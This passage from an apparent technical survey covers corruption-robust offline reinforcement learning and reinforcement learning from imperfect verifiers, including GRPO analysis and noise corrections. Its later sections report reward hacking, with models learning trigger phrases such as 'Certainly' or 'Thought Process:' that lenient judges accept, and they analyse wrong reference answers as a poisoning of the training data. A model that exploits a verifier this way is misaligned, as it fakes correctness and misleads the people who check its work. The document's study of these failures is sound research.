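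The proof uses a tabular problem, where d is the number of state-action pairs. For example, it could have 50 states with 4 actions each, so that d = 200, with episodes of 20 steps, a million records and ε = 0.1%. The states form a tree that the agent enters at the top. In each state, two actions move the agent down and two leave it in place, except at the bottom level, where all four leave it in place. The agent can reach any state within 5 steps, which leaves at least 15 steps to repeat an action there.

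In environment M, one action at the bottom gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, and every other action gives 0. Environment M′ is the same, except that the rarest state-action pair in the dataset gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2. That pair has at most 5,000 records, so at most about 1,000 of them show a reward. The adversary may falsify 1,000 records, so it can usually change nearly all of these rewards to 0. With reasonable probability it can change all of them, and the dataset from M′ then looks exactly like one from M.

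A learner that repeats the action with visible rewards loses at least 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 in M′, and one that repeats the rare action loses 1.5 in M. A learner that splits its time equally between the two actions still loses at least 0.75 in each environment. The hidden reward rate is dε, and the agent could collect it for most of the H steps, so the loss is of order Hdε.

(The published proof takes the rarest of all pairs, but this might be an action that leads down the tree, which the agent can take only once per episode. Choosing the rarest action that stays put repairs the proof. At least half of all pairs are of this kind, so the constant is at worst half as large.)

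The online lower bound, which is of order Hε in this notation, has no factor d because its proof uses only one choice between two actions, and the learner can try both as often as it likes. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether online learners can avoid the factor d. A rough argument, not a published result, suggests that they cannot always avoid it. A strong adversary can hide one good action among d, as in the lower bound on regret. That action may get only about 1/d of the tries, so the adversary can hide a success rate of order dε. This is consistent with the guarantee for NPG, which also weakens as the number of actions grows.

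### Robust value iteration

Value iteration computes the values of the best actions backwards, starting from the last step of the episode. Zhang and colleagues make it robust by changing the regression at each step:

1. Split the records at random into H groups, one for each step of the episode.
2. Start at the last step, after which there are no more rewards.
3. For each record in the group, add its reward to the estimated value of its next state. Fit these sums to the features with a regression method that tolerates a share ε of false data.
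4. Subtract a penalty from the fitted values if the data cover some actions poorly, and clip the results to the range of possible returns.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, use that result as the state's value, and go back one step.

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, ordinary least squares is robust enough for the third step. The method also works as a component of other methods. For instance, *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses it as the offline learner for preference data.

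Under uniform coverage the method needs no penalty. With enough data, its gap is at most of order

(σ + H)H²ε/ξ,

where σ measures the noise in the rewards and ξ the coverage of the weakest feature direction. The learner needs to know neither ε nor ξ, provided that its regression method does not need them. This makes the method level-agnostic. If the data are spread as evenly as possible, ξ is about 1/d and the bound becomes H³dε for small σ, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of H².

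That factor makes a large difference. With noiseless rewards and all constants set to 1, the bound in the example with 200 pairs and 20 steps is below the largest possible return only if the adversary corrupts fewer than one record in 80,000.

### Penalties for poorly covered actions

Most datasets do not cover every action. Medical records, for example, contain few cases of treatments that doctors consider harmful. The fitted value of such an action may be much too high, either by chance or because of false records, and value iteration would then choose it. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting from each fitted value a penalty at least as large as its possible error.

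Leaving out constants and factors of d, the part of the penalty that accounts for corruption is

H√ε × √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

where φ is the feature vector of the pair and Λ is the average of φφᵀ over the data plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. In a tabular problem this is roughly H√(ε/q), where q is the pair's share of the data. With H = 1 and ε = 1%, the penalty is 0.2 for a pair with 25% of the data. For a pair with 1% of the data it is 1, as large as the largest possible reward.

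With high probability, these penalties make the estimated values too low. The learned policy's value then falls short of a comparison policy's by at most twice the sum of the penalties along the comparison policy's own path, so penalties on actions that the comparison policy never takes do not count. For small σ and plentiful data, Zhang and colleagues obtain a gap of order H²d√(κε), where κ measures only how well the data cover the comparison policy, which need not be the best one.

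The penalty is often larger than necessary. When returns are bounded, corrupting 1% of all records can shift the average of a pair with 25% of the data by only about 0.04, not 0.2. Lykouris and colleagues used a penalty that scales this way, Hε/q in a tabular problem, but for general features it can grow far beyond the actual error when one feature direction is rare. Zhang and colleagues simulated this penalty and their own with three features, a million data points and 1% corruption. The Lykouris penalty was close to the largest possible error when coverage was good, but it grew rapidly as one direction became rarer. Zhang and colleagues' penalty was looser under good coverage but stayed bounded under poor coverage. A penalty that is tight in both cases might improve the rate from √ε to ε, but they leave this as an open problem.

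Both penalties require the user to supply ε or an upper bound on it. If the value is too low, a rare action with inflated rewards may still look best. If it is too high, the learner rejects good actions that have few records.

### Why no method can adapt to an unknown ε

Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do without this input when the data only have to cover one good policy. Their proof uses a problem with one step and two actions. Suppose the dataset has 10,000 records. Action 1 appears in 100 of them, always with a reward of 1, and action 2 appears in the other 9,900, with an average reward of 0.5. The learner knows that the adversary has corrupted either none or 1% of the records, but not which.

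| | Clean data | 1% corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True reward of action 1 | 1 | 0 |
| True average reward of action 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What the adversary did | Nothing | Changed 100 rewards of action 1 from 0 to 1 |
| Loss from choosing action 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Loss from choosing action 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The records are the same in both cases, so the learner must make the same choice. A hundred times as many records would not help, because the adversary could then falsify 10,000 of them, which is enough to falsify all the data on action 1. Choosing between the actions at random loses 0.25 in both cases.

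A method whose gap vanishes on clean data as the dataset grows has to choose action 1 here. It then loses 0.5 in the corrupted case, even though 99% of the data concern the action that is really best, so κ is only 1.01. The theorem states this for every ε up to one half: some environment forces a gap of at least 0.5 on such a method with probability at least 1/4. (The probability enters because the number of records of action 1 varies by chance and may exceed the adversary's budget.)

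The loss is smaller when action 1 is more common in the data. In the general construction, action 1 makes up a share p of the data and appears better than action 2 by ε/(2p), but if the data are corrupted, it is actually worse by the same amount. With p = 10% and ε = 1%, the loss from a wrong choice is 0.05.

A learner that knows 1% of the records are false can choose action 2, and the penalty of 1 on action 1 leads it to do so. A learner that assumes 1% corruption as a precaution makes the same choice when the data are clean, and then loses 0.5 no matter how many records it has. Its guarantee allows this loss because only 1% of the data cover the best action in the clean case, which makes κ equal to 100 and √(κε) equal to 1.

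The level-agnostic result under uniform coverage is also consistent with the theorem. In this dataset ξ is 1%, so the bound of order ε/ξ is at least as large as the highest possible reward. Value iteration without a penalty chooses action 1 in both cases and is wrong in one of them, but its guarantee allows this error. The theorem rules out a stronger guarantee that adapts to ε and depends only on how well the data cover a good policy.

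### What NPG has and an offline learner lacks

NPG achieves a gap of order √ε without knowing ε. Zhang and colleagues reconcile this with the theorem by explaining that an offline learner, unlike NPG, cannot evaluate its current policy with new data. In the two-action problem, an online learner could try both actions equally often. An adversary who corrupts 1% of the data could then falsify at most 2% of the records of action 1, far too few to make an action with reward 0 look better than one with reward 0.5.

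Collecting new data helps even if the starting distribution ν is as lopsided as the dataset. Suppose a one-state environment with γ = 0.9 offers the same two actions at every step, and ν gives action 1 a probability of only 1%. At least a tenth of NPG's data points come directly from ν, and the current policy generates the rest. NPG starts with equal probabilities for both actions, so action 1 makes up about 45% of the data in the first update. If false data later made action 1 look attractive, its share would rise again.

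NPG's guarantee also assumes more about coverage. Its κ is computed using the best policy's states and random actions, so ν has to cover the alternatives as well as the best action. For a distribution with 1% on action 1 and 99% on action 2, this κ is 0.5/0.01 = 50. With two actions and ε = 1%, √(|A|κε) is then 1, so the guarantee is vacuous in the one-step problem. The offline κ of 1.01 doesn't reflect the lack of data on the alternative, which is where the adversary attacks.

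When a dataset may be corrupted, a few reliable trials can therefore be more useful than many additional old records. Ten uncorrupted trials of action 1 would show whether it always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 0.

### Uncertainty weighting with a known budget

The penalty of Zhang and colleagues gives a gap of order √ε, while their lower bound is of order ε. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) closes this difference under stronger coverage by giving less weight to records of unfamiliar actions. The method allows action values that are not linear in the features, such as those computed by neural networks.

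They measure corruption as a total budget C, the sum of the shifts at only the recorded states and actions. Their adversary acts during data collection, after seeing the state and action, so a false next state changes the rest of the episode. Zhang and colleagues' adversary instead edits a finished dataset.

As in the rule used for bandits, a record whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold α has its weight reduced to α divided by that uncertainty. An online learner can calculate each weight from earlier observations, but in a fixed dataset each weight depends on all the others. Ye and colleagues therefore start with every weight at 1 and recalculate them all repeatedly until none changes by more than a factor of two.

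Suppose α is 0.1 and an action's uncertainty is 1/√(1 + w), where w is the total weight of its records. An action with four records starts with w = 4 and an uncertainty of 0.45, so each record's weight falls to 0.22. The total weight is then 0.89, the uncertainty rises to 0.73, and each weight falls to 0.14. This last change is less than twofold, so the procedure stops. The four records together now count for about half an ordinary record, while the records of an action that appears thousands of times keep their full weight.

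In ordinary regression, corruption can raise the total squared error over the data to order C, so a safe penalty has to grow with √C. With the weights, the square root of the weighted squared error is at most of order

αC + √(log N),

where N now measures the size of the class of functions the learner may fit. Setting α in proportion to 1/C keeps the first term from growing with C. For linear problems with evenly spread data, the resulting gap after n episodes is of order

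Hd^(3/2)/√n + dC/n.

The second term matches a lower bound that Ye and colleagues adapt from the construction with the rare pair. If C is a fixed fraction of n, this term is proportional to that fraction, not to its square root. However, this form of the bound requires data in every feature direction.

The formula for α contains C, so Ye and colleagues suggest α = 1/√n for users who do not know C. Like the choice of √T for bandits, this preserves the clean-data rate only for C up to order √n. They leave finding a method for larger unknown budgets as an open problem. The two-action example shows that such a method would have to assume more than coverage of one good policy.

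### More features than records

All the bounds above grow with d, so they are useless if there are more features than records. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation, assuming that only s of the d features affect the rewards and transitions and that the learner does not know which ones. The adversary may corrupt a share ε of whole episodes.

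Under uniform coverage, value iteration still works if its regression method looks for solutions with few active features. The gap is then of order H³s√ε/ξ, and d appears only in logarithms.

When the data covers only one good policy, the penalties are a problem. Value iteration chooses actions after estimating their values, so it tends to choose those it has overestimated. The penalty must therefore be large enough for each state-action pair separately. The error in the fitted vector involves at most 2s features, but which ones is unknown, so the penalty for each pair has to allow for the worst 2s.

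For example, suppose there are 10,000 features, 5 of them matter, and each feature is 1 in a random 1% of pairs and 0 otherwise. (This is not a published result.) In any fixed set of 10 features, on average 0.1 features equal 1. But about 100 features equal 1 in a typical pair, so all 10 features in the worst set for that pair equal 1. If the data cover all directions equally, the squared penalty is about 100 times what a learner given the right set would need.

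In a similar example from Tran and colleagues, each feature is 1 with probability one half, and the factor is only about 2. Their argument shows why the standard analysis of value iteration breaks down, but it does not prove that every form of value iteration fails.

Actor-critic methods avoid these penalties. They alternate between improving a policy (the actor) and estimating its value (the critic). In Tran and colleagues' method, the actor uses the same update as NPG. The critic then searches for the lowest starting-state value of the current policy that is consistent with the data, within a tolerance for regression errors. Because the policy is fixed before this search, the estimate only has to avoid overstating that policy's overall return, and it may be too high at individual state-action pairs.

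The gap is of order H³√(κsε) once there are enough data. This is better than any known bound for value iteration in this setting, and Tran and colleagues describe it as the first meaningful guarantee under single-policy coverage when there are more features than records. The bound is still weak in absolute terms. With H = 10, s = 5, κ = 1 and all constants set to 1, it is smaller than the largest possible return only if fewer than one episode in 50,000 is corrupt.

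The regression method behind this result is too slow for large problems. A faster regression method gives a gap of order H³√(κs) × ε^(1/4), but the critic's search remains slow because it must limit the number of active features. Removing that limit could bring back a factor of √d. The critic's tolerance also depends on ε, so the method is not level-agnostic. Switching from value iteration to policy updates cannot remove this dependence, because the two-action example applies to every algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset.

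### Experiments on corrupted benchmarks

Ye and colleagues tested UWMSG, a neural-network version of their method, on datasets from three MuJoCo tasks. UWMSG trains ten networks to estimate action values and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. Without the weights, it is the same as an existing method called MSG. The researchers corrupted either the rewards or the transitions, with either random noise or an adversarial attack, and ran each method with ten random seeds. The table shows average returns over these four kinds of corruption.

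| Task | UWMSG | MSG | EDAC | SAC-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 3,471 | 1,177 | 1,841 | 1,747 |
| Walker2d | 1,712 | 943 | 12 | −1 |
| Hopper | 1,455 | 1,130 | 37 | 75 |
| All three | 2,213 | 1,084 | 630 | 607 |

UWMSG had a higher average return than MSG in all twelve combinations of task and corruption. The reported average improvement of 104% depends heavily on Half-Cheetah, where returns are larger. The improvement on the other two tasks together was 53%. Results also varied widely between seeds. On Half-Cheetah with random changes to the transitions, UWMSG's average return was 1,425 with a standard deviation of 1,660.

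Ye and colleagues calculate α from C in their theory but tuned it in their experiments. The experiments therefore do not test how well the method works when the user sets α from a wrong estimate of C. Tuning can also hide the difficulty of not knowing the corruption level. If researchers choose settings by running the trained policies in a clean simulator, they use reliable feedback that an offline learner lacks.

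In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) do not estimate action values. They start from Decision Transformer, a network that reads a sequence of states, actions and desired future returns and predicts the next action, as a language model predicts the next word. In a first comparison on three MuJoCo tasks, they added random noise of up to one standard deviation to 30% of the records. Most offline methods got much worse, especially with only 10% of the original episodes, but Decision Transformer held up well without any special protection.

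Their improved version, Robust Decision Transformer, adds three safeguards:

- During training, it randomly switches off parts of the network's internal representation of the inputs, so that the network relies less on any one false input.
- It gives each recorded action or reward a weight of exp(−βδ²), where δ is the network's prediction error. With β = 1, an error of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.78 and an error of 3 a weight of about 0.0001.
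- It replaces actions and rewards that have unusually large prediction errors with the network's own predictions.

Xu and colleagues report a 29% improvement over Decision Transformer on small datasets from MuJoCo and two sets of robot-manipulation tasks, Kitchen and Adroit. The main experiments again used a corruption rate of 30%, with both random and adversarial changes. None of the three safeguards takes the corruption rate as an input, but β still needs tuning because its best value differs between tasks.

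The two-action example suggests one reason why such methods resist corruption, although this is not a finding of the paper. Of the 10,000 records, 5,050 show a reward of 1, and only 100 of these come from action 1. A model that imitates the actions that led to a reward of 1 therefore chooses action 2 about 98% of the time. It loses only 0.01 if the records of action 1 are false, but 0.49 if they are true. The model resists the false records because it seldom chooses actions with few records, even when those actions are better.

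## Language models trained on unreliable feedback

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the corresponding decision process, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Adding the token to the text gives the next state, so the transitions are not random. The reward usually comes only after the last token. We can therefore treat a complete answer as a single action and each prompt as a bandit problem with a vast number of actions.

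In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a verifier, an automatic check that marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0). The verifier may compare the answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, run a program against a set of tests, or use another language model to judge the answer. All three methods make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifiers. Those that match answers by fixed rules mostly err by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected format. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right. Language models used as judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Some judges approve an answer that consists of a single colon.

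### How GRPO compares answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the policy gradient method that most studies of RLVR use. Unlike NPG, it does not fit action values by regression. It compares several answers to the same prompt:

1. Sample a group of answers from the current model.
2. Get a reward for each answer from the verifier.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
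4. Adjust the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

Two safeguards limit how much the model changes. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one update. A penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model keeps the trained model close to it.

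Suppose the model gives eight answers and two of them are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages with two right answers are 0.75 and −0.25.

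### Random errors shrink the signal

A verifier has two error rates. The rate ρ₀ is the probability that it accepts a wrong answer, and ρ₁ is the probability that it rejects a right one. Assume for now that these probabilities are the same for all wrong answers and for all right answers. A right answer then earns an expected reward of 1 − ρ₁ and a wrong one earns ρ₀. The difference, which would be 1 with a perfect verifier, is

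J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁.

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, right answers get an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so J is 0.7. If both rates equal ρ, J is 1 − 2ρ, the same factor as for the random label flips discussed earlier.

If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the group's expected mean reward is m = ρ₀ + Jp. Subtracting the mean removes ρ₀, so the expected gradient of Dr. GRPO (before clipping and the KL penalty) is exactly J times the gradient with clean rewards. When J is positive, random errors make the updates smaller but do not change their average direction. When J is zero, for example because the verifier's output is random with equal odds of either verdict, right and wrong answers receive the same reward on average and the model drifts at random. When J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than right ones, and training makes the model worse.

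GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds another factor. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the gradient shrinks by

J × √(p(1 − p)) / √(m(1 − m)).

The table applies this to the same error rates, 0.1 and 0.2.

| Model's success rate on the prompt | Factor in Dr. GRPO | Factor in GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
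| 95% | 0.70 | 0.36 |

With a perfect verifier, the rewards for a very hard or very easy prompt hardly vary, so GRPO divides by a small standard deviation and enlarges the few informative differences. Verifier errors add variation, which increases the standard deviation. GRPO therefore loses most of its signal on prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

The division also makes accepting wrong answers do more harm than rejecting right ones on hard prompts, and less harm on easy prompts. At a success rate of 5% and J = 0.7, GRPO's factor is 0.32 if all the errors are acceptances of wrong answers and 0.83 if they are all rejections of right ones.

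### Slower learning or a worse model

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether random errors only slow learning or also change its outcome. They model GRPO without clipping or a KL penalty, using a differential equation for the probability of a wrong answer. If J is positive and the model is sometimes right at the start, this probability falls to 0, as it does with clean rewards. If J is negative, it rises to 1.

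Even when verifier errors only slow training, the slowdown can be large. With clean rewards, the share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t², where t is the training time. If the verifier sometimes rejects right answers, it falls only as 1/t. For error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the paper's formulas give 57 units of time to reach 1% wrong answers, compared with 20 for clean rewards. Reaching 0.01% takes about 5,700 units, compared with 200 for clean rewards.

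El Mansouri and colleagues keep the KL penalty in their analysis and reach a different conclusion. The model settles where the gain from further improvement no longer outweighs the penalty, and a weaker signal brings that point forward. Suppose the starting model is right 30% of the time and β is 2, a strong penalty that makes the effect easy to see. With clean rewards, repeated updates settle at a success rate of 54%. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 they settle at 47%, and more training does not close the difference. (In their model, every update also leaves the success rate above that of the starting model as long as J is positive.)

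The two results are compatible because only one includes a penalty. In practice, training also stops after a fixed number of steps, so a model that learns more slowly ends up worse even without a penalty.

### Errors that depend on the answer

The factor J rests on the assumption that the verifier is equally likely to accept every wrong answer. Real verifiers accept some wrong answers more often than others, and a model can learn during training which ones pass.

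In this hypothetical example, which is not a published result, a judge accepts every answer that contains a certain phrase. It rejects all other wrong answers and 20% of the other right answers. At first, a tenth of the model's wrong answers and none of its right ones contain the phrase. ρ₀ is then 0.1, ρ₁ is 0.2 and J is 0.7, so the theory for random errors predicts steady progress. But an answer with the phrase always gets a reward of 1, while a right answer without it gets 0.8 on average, so the model learns to use the phrase. Once all its answers contain it, ρ₀ is 1, ρ₁ is 0 and J is 0, and the reward no longer depends on whether the answer is right. Measuring the error rates before training would not have revealed this problem.

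Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues on this kind of error. When a checker for arithmetic tasks accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. When the checker instead accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%. A trigger word that worked only half the time did not cause this harm, because the model gained too little from using it. The same thing happens with real judges. When one model was trained against a judge that accepted answers with a methodical opening, 94% of its outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:".

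A verifier can also make errors that depend on the answer but that the model cannot exploit. Some tests in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, are too lenient. In one study, these tests raised training rewards by 8 points without changing accuracy on other problems.

### Three experiments with three conclusions

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to write Python programs, and randomly corrupted the test results. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as their theory predicts. According to Gupta and Joshi, clean training reached a final score of 20.8, while training at J = 0.3 reached 16.0 when most of the errors were rejections and 14.6 when most were acceptances. That order fits the calculation above, since a model with such low scores mostly faces hard prompts. The runs went through the data only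 twice, so they don't show whether the models trained on corrupted results would eventually have caught up with the clean one.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained several larger models on the 374 training problems of MBPP. The reward was the share of three tests that a program passed, with a small penalty for a wrong format. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they inverted all the test results for its whole group of answers with a fixed probability. Qwen3 8B started at a score of 0.487 and reached 0.890 on clean data. With 5% to 20% of groups inverted, its scores late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean-data score, and with 30% they stayed within about 2 points. At 40% they dropped substantially. The 95% interval for the difference from clean data at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of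 1.8, so the data do not rule out a larger effect.

They also compared four ways of corrupting 10% of the results. The table shows the scores at the end of training.

| What the corruption inverts | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for a whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for a whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests of a single answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
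| Single test results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Most of the last three rows rest on one or two runs, so the small differences mean little. But inverting whole groups should do less harm than independent errors in single answers, because it changes the sign of every advantage in the group without changing the standard deviation. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average signal is multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. Independent errors also increase the standard deviation, so at the same error rate, with right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate of one in eight, GRPO's factor is 0.66. More than half of the groups with one right answer among eight would also contain at least one wrong answer that the verifier accepted.

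When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that predicted their results, the best score depended heavily on the size of that model. It was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. Each model verifier's score comes from a single run.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, corrupted the reference answers but not the verifier. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 mathematics problems, using the model's own wrong answers as the reference answers. Accuracy was lower than with clean training by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME competition problems and 8.5 on AMC competition problems. This was no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box. When 10% of the reference answers were wrong, accuracy fell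 by an average of 1.5 points. Training with random numbers as reference answers left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points less accurate than before training.

Zhu and Kang also tested human errors in BIRD, a dataset of questions in ordinary language with matching database queries. They checked 600 examples by hand and had to correct 372 (62%). Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones.

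### Why the results disagree

The kind of error explains most of the disagreement. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, a problem with inverted results usually has the right ones the next time it comes up, whereas a wrong reference answer stays wrong. For a question with a wrong reference answer, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts every answer that matches the reference, so ρ₁ is 1 and J is −ρ₀. If a quarter of the model's wrong answers match the reference, J is −0.25, and each pass through the data makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

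A model can learn wrong answers to some questions even when the average J over all questions is positive. If half the questions have perfect labels (J = 1) and J is −0.25 for the other half, the average is 0.375, which suggests slow but steady learning. But a model that can tell the two halves apart can learn the right answers to the first half and the wrong answers to the second.

The model collapsed when trained on random reference answers, although one would expect it to drift, since such answers almost never match anything and J is therefore close to 0. Dividing by the standard deviation may explain the collapse. Zhu and Kang used groups of 16, so if one wrong answer in a group matches the random number by chance, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9, and this rare match produces a large update.

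Some earlier evidence for robustness came from supposedly wrong data that included right answers. Shao and colleagues reported that a model trained on entirely wrong reference answers came within 5% of clean training on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of these answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems have several valid answers, and some right answers had failed an automatic comparison because of their format. A fuller check with language models and manual inspection removed 16.4% of the set, or roughly 2,500 problems with apparently right answers. The model had therefore trained on these, in addition to whatever it gained from learning the format.

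The effect of unreliable feedback also depends on the base model. Gupta and Joshi report that coin-toss rewards, for which J is 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test during its original training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them from memory, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. Another is that clipping strengthens habits the model already has. Researchers have not settled the question. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, so it is hard to tell how well their results apply to other models. In one experiment that inverted the rewards for whole questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 at an inversion rate of 40%, compared with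 75.9% on clean rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

The tasks differ as well. Plesner and colleagues studied short programs with reliable tests, and added only a small check on multiple-choice science questions, where one run with 30% of groups inverted scored 0.603 and one clean run scored 0.600. The claim in their title applies to these conditions and does not show that training tolerates a verifier that makes the same mistake every time.

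### Correcting the reward

If the error rates are known, one can try to correct for them, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do so.

The backward correction replaces the observed reward R with (R − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁). If ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, an acceptance counts as 1.29 and a rejection as −0.14. A right answer then earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, as with a perfect verifier. The method requires knowing both error rates. It also magnifies chance variation when J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ is small, because the two corrected values are 1/J apart, which is 10 when J = 0.1.

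The forward correction requires only ρ₁. It multiplies the gradient of an accepted answer's log-probability by ρ₁ and that of a rejected answer by ρ₁ − 1. With ρ₁ = 0.2, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0 for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so the expected update is 0.7 times the clean gradient.

This correction is modest. Its weight is the observed reward minus the constant 1 − ρ₁, and subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the expected policy gradient, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. The expected direction would therefore be right for any value of ρ₁, even a wrong one, and it was already right without the correction. The correction does change the random variation of the updates. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, because Cai and colleagues pass these weights to GRPO directly.

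The backward correction has no effect if ordinary GRPO processes the corrected rewards, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or positive scaling. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after that step. El Mansouri and colleagues use the same formula but replace the divisor with an estimate of the standard deviation that clean rewards would have had. To calculate it, they take the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part contributed by the verifier's errors.

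#### Where the error rates come from

Cai and colleagues estimate ρ₁, the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, during training. A rule-based checker marks every answer, and a small language model rechecks a random sample of the rejected ones. Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and the small model overturns 6 of a sample of 60. At that rate, about 60 of the 600 rejected answers are correct. Adding the 400 accepted answers gives 460 correct answers, so the estimate of ρ₁ is about 60/460, or 13%. This method assumes that the checker accepts no wrong answers and that the small model is reliable.

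El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems, for which they know the answers, and measure both rates on them. To get enough wrong answers, they alter numbers in right ones or add bugs to working programs. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this gives 747 right answers and 747 wrong ones. Their theory bounds the error in J by 0.108 with 95% confidence, which is 18% to 24% of J for the two reward models they tested. The bound covers only sampling error. A model's own mistakes may be more convincing than a right answer with one number changed, so the true ρ₀ could be higher. They also use the same two rates for every prompt.

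#### How well the corrections work

The table shows the accuracy of two small models on GSM8K after training with Dr. GRPO and artificial random errors.

| Model | ρ₀, ρ₁ | Clean rewards | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.1, 0.2 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.4, 0.5 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1, 0.2 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4, 0.5 | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

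The correction helped in every row, and in one the corrected model even beat the model trained on clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a form of regularisation. A simpler explanation may be that the original learning rate was too low or the KL penalty too strong for the Llama model. In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, 1/J. With plain gradient steps, this is equivalent to raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty by that factor, which is 1.43 at J = 0.7. Retuning both settings for the uncorrected runs would test this explanation.

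With real reward models in place of artificial errors, the gains were 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K and 0.1 to 1.5 points on programming problems.

In El Mansouri and colleagues' test of ordinary GRPO, one version corrects the rewards and then divides by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards. This should give exactly the same updates as no correction, yet its accuracy with one reward model was 72.8%, compared with 76.5% for the uncorrected run. If the updates are identical, the 3.7-point difference can only come from randomness in training or details of the code, though El Mansouri and colleagues take it as a sign that correcting the mean alone does harm. The full correction reached 79.1%, and its gain of 2.7 points over the uncorrected run is smaller than the difference between the two supposedly equivalent runs.

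Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction scored 31.2, against 20.4 without correction, in a test with errors that depend on the answer's format. With real verifiers, it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. It did not help on Zhu and Kang's wrong reference answers. When half of the answers were wrong, it performed about as well as plain GRPO and more than 3 points below training on clean data. Dividing by an average J cannot reverse the sign on questions where J is negative. According to Gupta and Joshi, the only remedy that worked for wrong references was rechecking the labels, and nobody has tested either correction on errors that a model can learn to exploit.

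### Guarantees against an adversary

The guarantees described so far for GRPO and its corrections hold only for random errors, and none of them limits the damage from an adversary that chooses which answers to mismark. Gupta and Joshi list a theory of exploitable errors for GRPO as an open problem. The robustness theorem for NPG does not provide one, because it assumes linear action values and a good starting distribution, and its proof analyses a regression that GRPO does not perform.

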